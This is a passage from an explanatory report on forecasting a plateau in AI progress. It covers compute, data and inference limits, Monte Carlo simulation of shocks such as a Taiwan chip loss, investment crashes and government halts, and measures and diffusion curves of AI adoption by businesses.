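**Training data.** Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites some projections in the AI Index that developers will run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. The model of Whitfill and colleagues does not include data, but the Llama test suggests how a shortage would affect its results. When Meta increased the size of its model but kept the amount of text constant, the gains from extra compute shrank. A data shortage could therefore lower *γ* while compute continued to grow. This is the falling-returns case, in which the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, might prevent this.

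### The AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report was published in November 2026. According to the report's summary, as presented in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), scaling up compute and data drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now running into limits on both, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference. Constantin adds that, because good data is scarce and compute is expensive, the panel looks to better algorithms, smaller systems and longer reasoning for further progress. The panel also judges that AI "is not yet paying its way".

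None of the twelve takeaways in the panel's report predicts a plateau, although the headline on Constantin's article, that scaling is "running out of road", could suggest otherwise. The last takeaway calls the recent pace unprecedented and adds that, if that pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. The report is evidence that experts see limits on one source of progress, but it leaves open whether inference can replace that source.

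### Can inference take over?

In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) doubts that reinforcement learning (RL) can scale cheaply. He argues that growth in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, has stalled, and that RL is a poor substitute. RL mostly helps by teaching models to use longer chains of thought, so developers get the benefit only by paying for more inference. Training is a one-off cost that they can spread over all their users, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model.

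His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, showing scores on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since RL gave roughly half the improvement, matching the gain from inference would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

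In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because a large amount of new compute was about to arrive and researchers could still find improvements. The rapid growth of 2026 is therefore not evidence against his forecast. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising despite the slowdown, because they largely ignore the cost of extra inference. If a rising time horizon doesn't count against his forecast, the forecast is harder to refute, so a good test of it would use a measure that includes cost.

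Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks need more inference but argues that the cost of a given task falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) in April 2025 and 5 million in December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

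The reply also gives reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, the estimate depends on slopes read from a few points, and RL methods have probably improved since o1. Epoch AI concedes that its cost trend may make small models look better than they are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress at the frontier has depended on more expensive models.

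Cheaper access to last year's capabilities does not by itself raise the frontier, but it helps if a constant budget buys several times more inference each year, which developers can spend on harder tasks. The trend in AI's cost relative to the people who could do the same work matters most. Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not risen. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that bills have grown partly because models do larger jobs. If the 3% estimate is right, inference spending per task could double five times before AI cost as much as a person. In that case, Ord's concern about cost looks premature for 2027, though his doubts about RL could still prove correct.

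Another reply is that progress would be fast even without more investment. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4, for a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of *γ*, the time horizon would then double about every 13 months. But in their model algorithmic progress would also slow, because experimental compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, so the time horizon would double only about every 28 months. Either way, growth would be below half its recent rate, so a forecaster could correctly record a slowdown even if the post is right about "immense growth".

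### From limits to a probability

The combined risk from memory, power and finance depends on how closely the three are linked, so a forecaster can't simply add them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 12% chance of cutting compute growth by more than half for at least a year before 2031. The chance that at least one does so is 32% if the three are independent and 12% if they always occur together. They are partly linked, because a fall in investment would reduce orders for both chips and power, so 20% is a reasonable middle value for the illustration.

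The forecast also depends on the chance that slower compute growth would produce a plateau. That chance would be 100% if the model were exactly right, but inference or better algorithms might compensate. Suppose it is 60%, the chance of a compute slowdown is 20%, and the chance of a plateau from some other cause if compute keeps growing is 5%. The total chance of a plateau is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. Raising the 60% to 90% gives 22%, while raising the chance of a compute slowdown from 20% to 32% gives 23%. In this example, whether the limits on compute are linked affects the forecast about as much as whether the model is right.

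## Simulating rare shocks

A model of compute growth does little to help forecast a plateau that starts with an invasion, a market crash or a government order. Forecasters can use a Monte Carlo simulation for these, drawing many random possible futures from stated probabilities and counting how often an outcome occurs. Simulation is useful when several kinds of shock can overlap, prolong one another or set one another off. For a single kind of shock with a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the answer directly.

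### Rate, severity and length

The main shocks to simulate are the loss of Taiwan's chip supply, a crash in AI investment, a binding government halt, and a war or pandemic. For each one, the forecaster needs an onset rate, a severity and a duration.

Severity is the size of the cut in growth. Suppose the time horizon normally doubles three times a year, and a plateau means fewer than 1.5 doublings a year. A shock that cuts growth by 30% leaves 2.1 doublings, so it doesn't cause a plateau. Two such shocks at once would leave 1.47, just under the threshold, so a detailed simulation should track the size of each cut. A simpler version uses only the share of shocks severe enough to cause a plateau on their own. The table uses the simpler version with invented numbers, and leaves out pandemics and wars elsewhere to keep the arithmetic short.

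| Shock | Shocks per year | Share that cause a plateau | Plateaus per year | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwanese chip supply | 2% | 50% | 1% | 3 years |
| Investment crash | 6% | 50% | 3% | 2 years |
| Binding government halt | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1 year |

### Inputs for a Taiwan shock

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and a naval blockade would be enough to interrupt the supply, according to the Czech news report *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* (Centrum.cz). A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the chance of a blockade as well as the chance of an invasion.

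The forecasting site Metaculus has asked about both. In November 2025, its forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10%, in answer to *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). On a related question, with only 90 forecasters, the chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 was 40%. A probability *P* over *h* years corresponds to a constant yearly rate of

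$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{h}$$

The invasion forecast covered about 2.1 years, which gives 5% a year. The blockade forecast covered 4.1 years, which gives 12% a year. Both rates are well above the 2% in the example.

Newer evidence suggests a lower invasion rate for 2027 and perhaps a higher one afterwards. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because of military delays and partly because Beijing hopes for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. If the governing party wins again, China may consider using force. Centrum.cz adds that purges have left two working members on the seven-seat commission that commands China's military, and that none of the officials quoted could say how long rebuilding it would take.

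A simulation can handle a rate that changes on a known date. For example, a rate of 0.2% in 2027 and 1.2% a year from 2028 to 2031 gives the same five-year chance of a shock as a constant rate of 1% a year, about 4.9%. But the shocks come later on average, so fewer of the resulting plateaus reach a two-year minimum before the window ends.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) has the fullest discussion of severity and length. They argue that even after a successful invasion of Taiwan, the chip factories could stop because of sabotage, missing engineers, a lack of imported gases and parts, or suppliers disabling the software remotely. They expect the supply of AI chips to fall drastically for many years, since factories elsewhere would have no spare capacity and moving a chip design to a new manufacturing process is slow. This supports a long mean length,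 but it is a judgement that can't be checked against a past case, because the supply of chips from Taiwan has never been lost.

### Inputs for the other shocks

Published odds of an investment crash vary widely. On 23 August 2026, an unofficial copy of the Polymarket betting page *AI bubble burst by...?* showed a 12% chance of an AI industry downturn by the end of the year. The bet pays out if at least three listed events, such as Nvidia's share price closing 50% below its peak, happen within 90 days. A 12% chance over about four months implies a constant rate of 36% a year, roughly ten times the onset rate of AI winters. However, the bet is about market prices, and developers with cash or long contracts could keep training models through a slump in shares.

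In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus both expect gradual AI progress but disagree about the chance of a crash, defined by the revenue of three AI companies. Remmelt puts it at about 25%, and Marcus at about 4%, mostly to allow for unusual events such as fraud at one of the companies. In the example, crash rates of 1.2% and 7.2% a year, which also differ by a factor of six, would put the five-year chance of any plateau at 27% and 46%.

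The economist Paul Krugman argues from earlier bubbles that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, he is unsure how deep it would be but expects a painfully slow recovery, with unemployment elevated for several years. This forecast makes a two-year mean for the length of the crash look reasonable or even short, if AI investment recovers no faster than the economy.

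There is less evidence on binding government halts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that regulation delays their milestone beyond 2042, or 1.8% a year if spread evenly over 20 years. The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 were binding but far too brief to count as a plateau. A constant annual rate is a crude assumption because governments react to events.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite an estimate that a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza has about a 1% chance of occurring each year, or 18% over 20 years. They give a natural pandemic only a 5% chance of delaying their milestone past the deadline. On those figures, fewer than a third of such pandemics would cause that delay, because vaccines might arrive quickly or the disruption might be short.

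If nobody has published odds, a forecaster can ask experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) lists as methods surveys, forecasting tournaments and the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a summary of one another's answers before giving final ratings.

### Drawing one future

The computer draws shocks one at a time. In the example, the three kinds of plateau begin at a combined rate of 8% a year. If *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, the wait until the next onset is −ln(*U*)/0.08 years. A second random number selects the cause, with probabilities of 1/8 for a chip loss, 3/8 for a crash and 4/8 for a halt. The plateau's length is −*μ* ln(*U*), where *U* is a new random number and *μ* is the mean length for that cause. The length formula assumes a constant ending rate, and a forecaster with evidence that the rate changes as a plateau ages can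 use another.

Suppose that in one run the first wait is 2.8 years and the shock is a crash that also lasts 2.8 years, from year 2.8 to year 5.6. The next wait, counted from the start of the crash, is 1.3 years, so a halt starts at year 4.1. It lasts 2.3 years, until year 6.4. The two overlap, so AI progress never recovers between them, and the simulation should record a single plateau of 3.6 years. Recording two would overstate the number of plateaus and understate their length. The run also has to continue past the fifth year until the plateau ends, or the simulation will produce censored cases of its own.

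### Probability and length together

Formulas give most of the answer in this example and can be used to check the code. The chance of at least one plateau beginning within five years is 1 − e^(−0.08 × 5), or **33%**. With constant ending rates, 51% of chip losses, 37% of crashes and 14% of halts last at least two years. Multiplying each share by its onset rate and adding the results gives a rate of 2.2% a year for shocks that last this long, or a **10%** chance of at least one beginning within five years.

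Merging overlaps makes little difference to these results, but it matters more for very long plateaus. The last row of the table adds a link between shocks.

| Treatment of shocks | Any plateau | At least 2 years | At least 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shock counted separately | 33% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Overlaps merged | 33% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Overlaps merged, and halts make crashes more likely | 33% | 12.5% | 3.8% |

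All figures count plateaus that begin within the window, even if they end after it. If the two years must also fall within the window, the 10.2% drops to about 6%.

A forecaster should report both the chance of a plateau and the distribution of plateau lengths. In the merged version, about half of the plateaus last less than a year, and the mean is 1.7 years. Someone who heard only the 33% chance of a plateau might plan for a long winter, which is a third as likely in the same simulation.

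### When one shock causes another

The first two rows assume that shocks are independent, which is rarely true. A government halt would reduce what AI companies could expect to earn, and investors might sell. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rate of crashes rises from 3% to 50% a year while a halt is in force.

The chance of any plateau stays at 33%, because the link between shocks doesn't change how often the first one arrives. But some halts that would have ended within a year now lead to crashes, which raises the chance of a plateau lasting at least two years by about a fifth, and the chance of one lasting at least five years by nearly half. A forecaster who cares about long plateaus should therefore spend more effort on the links between shocks than one who cares only about whether a plateau begins.

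There is almost no historical data on such links, so forecasters have to use conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a crash if a government halts training. AI systems could produce these cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still behind top human forecasters on such questions.

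Alexander also distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. Crashes might follow halts because halts frighten investors, or because a serious AI accident leads to both. The reason doesn't matter for estimating how often the two occur together. But a government that wants to know whether its own halt would cause a crash needs the causal effect, which a conditional forecast could badly overstate.

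### The cost of rarity

Rare outcomes need many runs. If an outcome has a small probability *p*, then about *pN* of *N* runs will contain it, and chance makes that number vary by roughly its square root. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{pN}}{pN} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome with a 10% relative error takes about 100 runs in which the outcome occurs. **If the probability is 0.001, that means about 100,000 runs in total.** Halving the error to 5% takes about 400,000 runs. Estimating the 33% chance of any plateau with a 10% relative error takes only about 200.

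A laptop can run the example 100,000 times in seconds. But if each run included a detailed economic model that took a minute, 100,000 runs would take 69 days.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making the rare event common and then correcting for it. The forecaster simulates shocks at a raised rate *λ′* instead of the true rate *λ*, and gives each run a weight equal to how much less or more likely it would have been at the true rate. A run with *N* onsets at particular times over *T* years has a probability density of *λ*ᴺe^(−*λT*) at the true rate and *λ′*ᴺe^(−*λ′T*) at the raised one. The weight is the ratio of the two:

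$$w = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda'}\right)^{N} e^{-(\lambda - \lambda')T}$$

If Taiwan's chip supply fails at a rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least two failures within five years is 0.12%. A forecaster can simulate this with the rate raised to 40% a year, so that the average run has two failures, and then weight the runs to correct for the higher rate. A run with exactly two failures gets a weight of (1/40)² × e^1.95, or 0.0044, and a run with three gets 0.00011. Runs with fewer than two count as zero. The average over all runs is still 0.12%, but a 10% relative error takes about 260 runs, compared with 83,000 at the true rate.

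Raising the rate too far makes the estimate worse. At 4 onsets a year, the average run has 20 onsets, and fewer than one run in a million has exactly two. Those runs would account for almost all of the true probability, so a simulation of ordinary size would miss them and give an estimate close to zero. If the forecaster raises the rate of only one kind of shock, *N* in the formula counts only that kind.

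### Why more runs cannot correct a wrong rate

Both methods reduce only the error from random sampling. At an assumed rate of 1% a year for chip losses, the probability of two losses within five years is about 0.12%. If the true rate is 4%, the probability is 1.8%, about fifteen times as high. Ten million runs at the wrong rate would make the 0.12% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

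A better use of extra runs is to draw a new rate at random for each, from a distribution that reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, which still averages 1%. The chance of at least one chip loss hardly changes, falling from 4.9% to 4.8%, but the chance of two rises from 0.12% to 0.19%, because two losses are far more likely if the rate is high. Fixing every rate at its best estimate therefore underestimates the chance of the worst futures.

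The list of shocks can also bias the result, because each added shock raises the chance of a plateau and a forecaster can always think of more. Ten extra shocks at 0.5% a year each would raise the example's probability from 33% to 48%. Forecasters should therefore compare the total annual rate with the historical one. The example's original 8% a year is more than double the 3.4% implied by the two AI winters, though still within the 95% interval of 0.7% to 11%. A forecaster who seriously proposed these rates would need a reason to think such shocks are more likely in the coming years than they were in the past.

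### Multiplying judged probabilities

In an essay for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They got this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, five for technical and industrial steps and five for avoiding "derailment". The derailment estimates are an early example of a shock list for AI.

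| Cause | Chance of derailment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | governments act as jobs and national security come under threat |
| War | 30% | 40% chance of a severe war, 75% chance that it delays AI past 2042 |
| Pandemic | 10% | 5% for natural and 5% for engineered pandemics |
| Delay caused by AI | 10% | for example, advanced AI itself advises slowing down |
| Depression | 5% | 10% chance of a depression, 50% chance that it delays AI past 2042 |

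The chance of avoiding all five shocks is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 38%, which leaves a 62% chance of derailment. The technical and industrial steps alone give a probability of 1.1%, so they account for most of the forecast's pessimism.

A plateau counts as derailment in this sense only if it makes AI miss the deadline for the milestone, so a two-year stall might not count while a shorter one might. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that, without derailment, the milestone would arrive late in the period. They advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially, since shocks would have less time to occur.

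The product of ten probabilities will be small almost whatever they are. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this objection, writing that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They respond that the steps are general enough to cover different routes to the milestone, and that each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps. For example, they raised the odds of war and regulation because a world close to the milestone would be less stable.

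That defence addresses the structure of the calculation but not how small errors compound. If all ten probabilities are too low by a factor of 1.2, their product is too low by a factor of six. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. On pandemics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they find it hard to be close to 100% confident. That is sensible for a single estimate, but taking 5% off for doubt at each of ten steps reduces the product by 40%.

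Multiplication also requires the right conditional probabilities, because the risks are linked, like the limits on compute. If the five derailments always happened together, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%. A simulation that draws every shock independently also ignores these links.

### Forecasts that leave shocks out

Some well-known forecasts exclude these events. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. The simulation above includes almost the same shocks,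 plus a fall in investment.

Lifland and Jurkovic also gave "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust for influences outside their models, such as geopolitics and the economy. In April 2025, Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, and his adjusted median was 2030. The adjustment moved Jurkovic's median from 2027 to 2028, and that of a group of three professional forecasters from 2032 to 2033. The adjustment covers everything the models omit, so these differences don't measure the expected delay from shocks alone.

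A forecast that excludes shocks can still serve as the normal trend in a simulation. Suppose a milestone is five years away on that trend, and progress stops completely during the plateaus in the example. Overlapping plateaus are merged, and halts and crashes occur independently. The median arrival time is still five years, because 67% of simulated futures contain no plateau before the milestone, so the median alone doesn't show the effect of shocks. The average delay is about eight months, and the milestone arrives more than a year late in roughly a fifth of futures.

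### Crashes without an outside shock

An investment crash need not come from outside the AI industry. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model a network of related technologies in which booms and busts arise from investment itself. Each technology has a supply *x*, a demand *y*, an investment *z* and a market capacity *u*:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x} &= b z - d x \\
\dot{y} &= r y\,(1 - y/u) - s \\
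\dot{z} &= s - c z \\
\dot{u} &= \sigma \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{k} y_k - y\Bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

A dot means the rate of change, *s* = *αxy* is the amount sold, and the sum runs over the technologies *k* connected to this one. Investment creates supply, and supply uses up demand, which recovers towards the market's capacity. Sales attract more investment at a rate set by *α*. In the last equation, demand for related technologies enlarges the market at a rate set by *σ*.

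For a single technology with a fixed capacity, the outcome depends on *α*. Supply dies out when *α* is below 0.001, the market settles down between 0.001 and 0.005, and above 0.005 it cycles between boom and bust indefinitely. In a network, cycles start at much lower rates of investment. With *α* at 0.001, raising *σ* from 0.001 to 0.005 turns a stable market into a chaotic one, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. Later booms and busts are generally larger than earlier ones, until demand collapses to zero. Networks with a few highly connected hubs become unstable sooner.

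Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate these behaviours and did not calibrate them to real systems. For the chaotic case, their main empirical comparison is a visual one with trading in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), a type of digital collectible whose market boomed and collapsed. They "do not suggest inevitability" but describe conditions under which AI winters become more likely. The model can't provide an onset date or a yearly rate because its unit of time isn't tied to months or years. Its variables are economic and don't measure capability.

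The model does give a reason to doubt a constant crash rate. If heavy investment makes a market unstable, the rate should rise during a boom and fall after a bust. A simulation could tie the crash rate to the level of AI investment, much as the earlier example tied it to government halts. It would still need an estimate of how strong the connection is, and the two AI winters are too few to provide one.

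## Forecasting a plateau in deployment

Use of AI can lag behind capability when customers don't need the new abilities or can't reorganise their work quickly enough, as with medical AI in hospitals. Use can then catch up while capability stalls.

Even among paying customers, capability and deployment seem only loosely linked. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) compares 19 kinds of company department, such as engineering and marketing. Departments whose typical tasks GPT-5.6 handled much better than its predecessor tended to shift more of their requests to OpenAI's most advanced models, but the correlation was only 0.34. Capability gains would then explain about 12% (0.34²) of the variation in that shift, and with so few departments the true correlation could well be zero.

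### Four measures of use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer version of the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. It found AI in 18% of firms, but in 32% when firms were weighted by employment. Of the firms with AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer, so the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how extensively they use it. Managers may also not count AI use that staff started on their own. In a survey described in MHL News' *Half of Small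 Business Workers Use AI*, half of small-business workers used AI at work, about twice the share of small firms that report using it to the Census Bureau.

The depth and breadth of deployment can change at different rates. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents McKinsey's annual survey, which asks whether organisations are scaling AI agents, meaning that they have moved beyond trials. The share doing so rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. A forecaster looking only at the smaller organisations would call this a stall.

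User numbers are easier to track, but most cover a single product. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly user figures OpenAI has published for ChatGPT. The most recent, from 2 December 2026, is over 1.2 billion users, including more than 100 million who pay.

| Period | Weekly users | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 250 million to 800 million | 1.7 |
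| October 2025 to late August 2026 | 800 million to 1 billion | 0.4 |
| Late August to the end of October 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 1.6 |

These rates are approximate because OpenAI rounds its figures and often gives them only as "over" some number. Still, growth in the middle period was less than a quarter of the earlier rate. That counts as a slowdown if the minimum duration is six months, but not if it is 12. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that blamed a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition, and that put the billion-user mark seven months behind OpenAI's projection. If people were moving to rival products, overall AI use may not have slowed. Adding up the rivals' figures can't show whether it did, because Google and Meta count monthly users rather than weekly ones, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen* points out.

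Hours of use and requests per user measure how heavily people use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) adds that the executives' use had grown by about half in under a year. At OpenAI, requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold between April and November 2026, and requests to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold. This growth could have happened even if the number of firms using AI had stayed the same. But requests are a poor measure of use if an agent sends dozens of them for a task that used to take one.

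Revenue is price times volume, so it can stall while use grows. If the price of a task fell fivefold in a year and customers bought five times as many, revenue would stay the same. For example, OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November 2026, although ChatGPT had just gone through one of its fastest periods of growth. Revenue also measures only what customers pay, which may be more than they get back. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

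| Measure | Can be flat while | Can grow while |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | existing users do far more | most firms use AI for one small task |
| Number of users | each user does more | people only switch between products |
| Hours or requests | better models need fewer attempts | agents send more requests for the same work |
| Revenue | prices fall as fast as use grows | prices rise and use doesn't |

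### When the question changes

In autumn 2025, several measures seemed to show business use of AI levelling off. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) cites a chart from the investment firm Apollo, based on Census data, that showed use among firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12% that summer. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that in one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In another, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year.

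The Census series can't show whether this slowdown was real. A government shutdown interrupted data collection that autumn, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Then, on 17 November, the Bureau changed its question from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", which a manager might not take to include drafting emails, to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Among the largest firms, the share saying yes rose from about 12% before the change to about 30% in the first months after it, so joining the two series would make a possible plateau look like rapid growth.

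The new series clearly shows growth. By October 2026, average use among the largest firms over six surveys was 40.7%. Even if use stalled in the summer of 2025, it was growing again by the following spring, so the stall would have been too short to count as a plateau under a 12-month minimum.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, in International Business Times UK, reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused these changes, but a forecaster should not treat the fall in "yes" answers as the start of a plateau.

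Comparing estimates from different surveys is no safer than comparing answers to different questions. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. It is better to track growth in AI use within one survey for as long as its question stays the same.

### Diffusion curves

Diffusion models describe how a product spreads through a population. The simplest is the logistic curve, the same S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons. If *a* is the share of firms that have adopted and *m* is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt, then

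$$\frac{da}{dt} = k\,a\left(1 - \frac{a}{m}\right)$$

Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few firms are left to persuade.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass added a second group in 1969, people who adopt without waiting for anyone else:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{a}{m}\right)(m - a)$$

Here *p* measures the influence of advertising and other outside sources, and *q* measures the influence of existing users. Setting *p* to zero gives the logistic curve again. Averages across many past products are roughly 0.03 a year for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, which puts the fastest growth at about 46% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. The number of new customers therefore starts to fall before half of the eventual users have adopted the product. For AI, *p* may be unusually high, since a software company can switch on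 an AI feature for all its customers at once.

As with capability, early data hardly constrain the ceiling. Take 18% of firms in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. On a logistic curve, ln(*a*/(*m* − *a*)) rises in a straight line. With a ceiling of 100%, it goes from −1.52 to −1.27 in those eight months, and 41 more months at that pace bring it to 0.02 at the end of 2029, which is 50% of firms. With a ceiling of 30%, it goes from 0.41 to 1.01 and then to 4.12, which is 29.5%. **Both curves pass exactly through the two observed points, so those points can't choose between them.**

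The table adds a ceiling based on what firms say. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same Census survey, reports that 56% of the state's firms did not plan to use AI within six months. Of these, 63% said AI was not applicable to their business. If those firms never adopt AI, the ceiling is about 64%. The last column shows when growth falls below 3 points a year, half the rate between the two observations.

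| Assumed ceiling | Early October 2026 | July 2027 | End of 2029 | Slowdown begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.3% | 29% | 50% | after 2029 |
| 64% | 23.2% | 29% | 45% | after 2029 |
| 30% | 23.0% | 26% | 30% | August 2027 |

The 18% and 22% are rounded from the observed figures of 17.3% in mid-November and 21.8% in late July. Using the exact figures would raise the 50% to 54%. All three ceilings are assumptions.

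By October the actual share was 24.6%, above all three curves. The curves differ by only 0.3 points at that date, far less than the usual movement between surveys, so the level alone is little help in estimating the ceiling. The pattern of growth is more informative. A curve with a 30% ceiling is steepest at 15%, so under that ceiling growth should have been slowing all year. Instead the share rose by 2.2 points between mid-November and early May, and by 5.1 points in the following five months. The Bureau began using a new sample in the summer, but there was no jump when it did. The faster growth makes a ceiling as low as 30% look unlikely, though it can't distinguish a 64% ceiling from a 100% one.

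The national share of firms using AI could still level off near 30% if adoption among small firms stopped growing soon, even though 40.7% of the largest firms already use it. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms, according to TechInformed, and only 21% to 24% of them use AI.

Asking people where adoption will level off doesn't help much. InfoCom's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey in which 44% of euro-area workers used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026. On average they expected 46% of workers in their own sector to use it in five years. That suggests a plateau, but the same survey's five-year forecast a year earlier was 34%, which reported use has already passed.

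Firms predict their own AI use fairly well six months ahead. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* compares firms' plans with what they did and finds an average gap of less than 2 percentage points. Use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and recently about as expected. Bonney and colleagues report that firms' plans in the winter of 2025–26 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the share reached 21.8% in late July. A drop in planned use would therefore be one of the earliest signs of a deployment plateau, appearing before a fitted curve could show one.

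### A pause that the curves leave out

Adoption only rises in both models, so neither can describe a technology that stalls and recovers, as the home telephone did in the United States. The table compares the share of households with a telephone, taken from the government's historical statistics, with a logistic curve. The curve passes through the 1920 and 1929 figures and assumes a ceiling of 100%.

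| Year | Households with a telephone | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35% | 35% |
| 1929 | 42% | 42% |
| 1933 | 31% | 45% |
| 1940 | 37% | 51% |
| 1945 | 46% | 55% |
| 1950 | 62% | 59% |

Millions of families gave up their telephones in the Depression, and the share of homes with one did not return to its 1929 level until about 1942. The curve is off by 14 percentage points in both 1933 and 1940 but by only 3 in 1950, so it was a decent forecast of long-run adoption but useless for forecasting a plateau. Someone who fitted a new curve in 1933 might have concluded that the ceiling was around 40%, yet within two decades most homes had a telephone.

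Forecasters can use diffusion curves to estimate the chance that adoption slows because a market is filling up. To estimate the chance of an interruption, they need onset rates and simulated shocks, as they do for capability.

### Telling the causes apart

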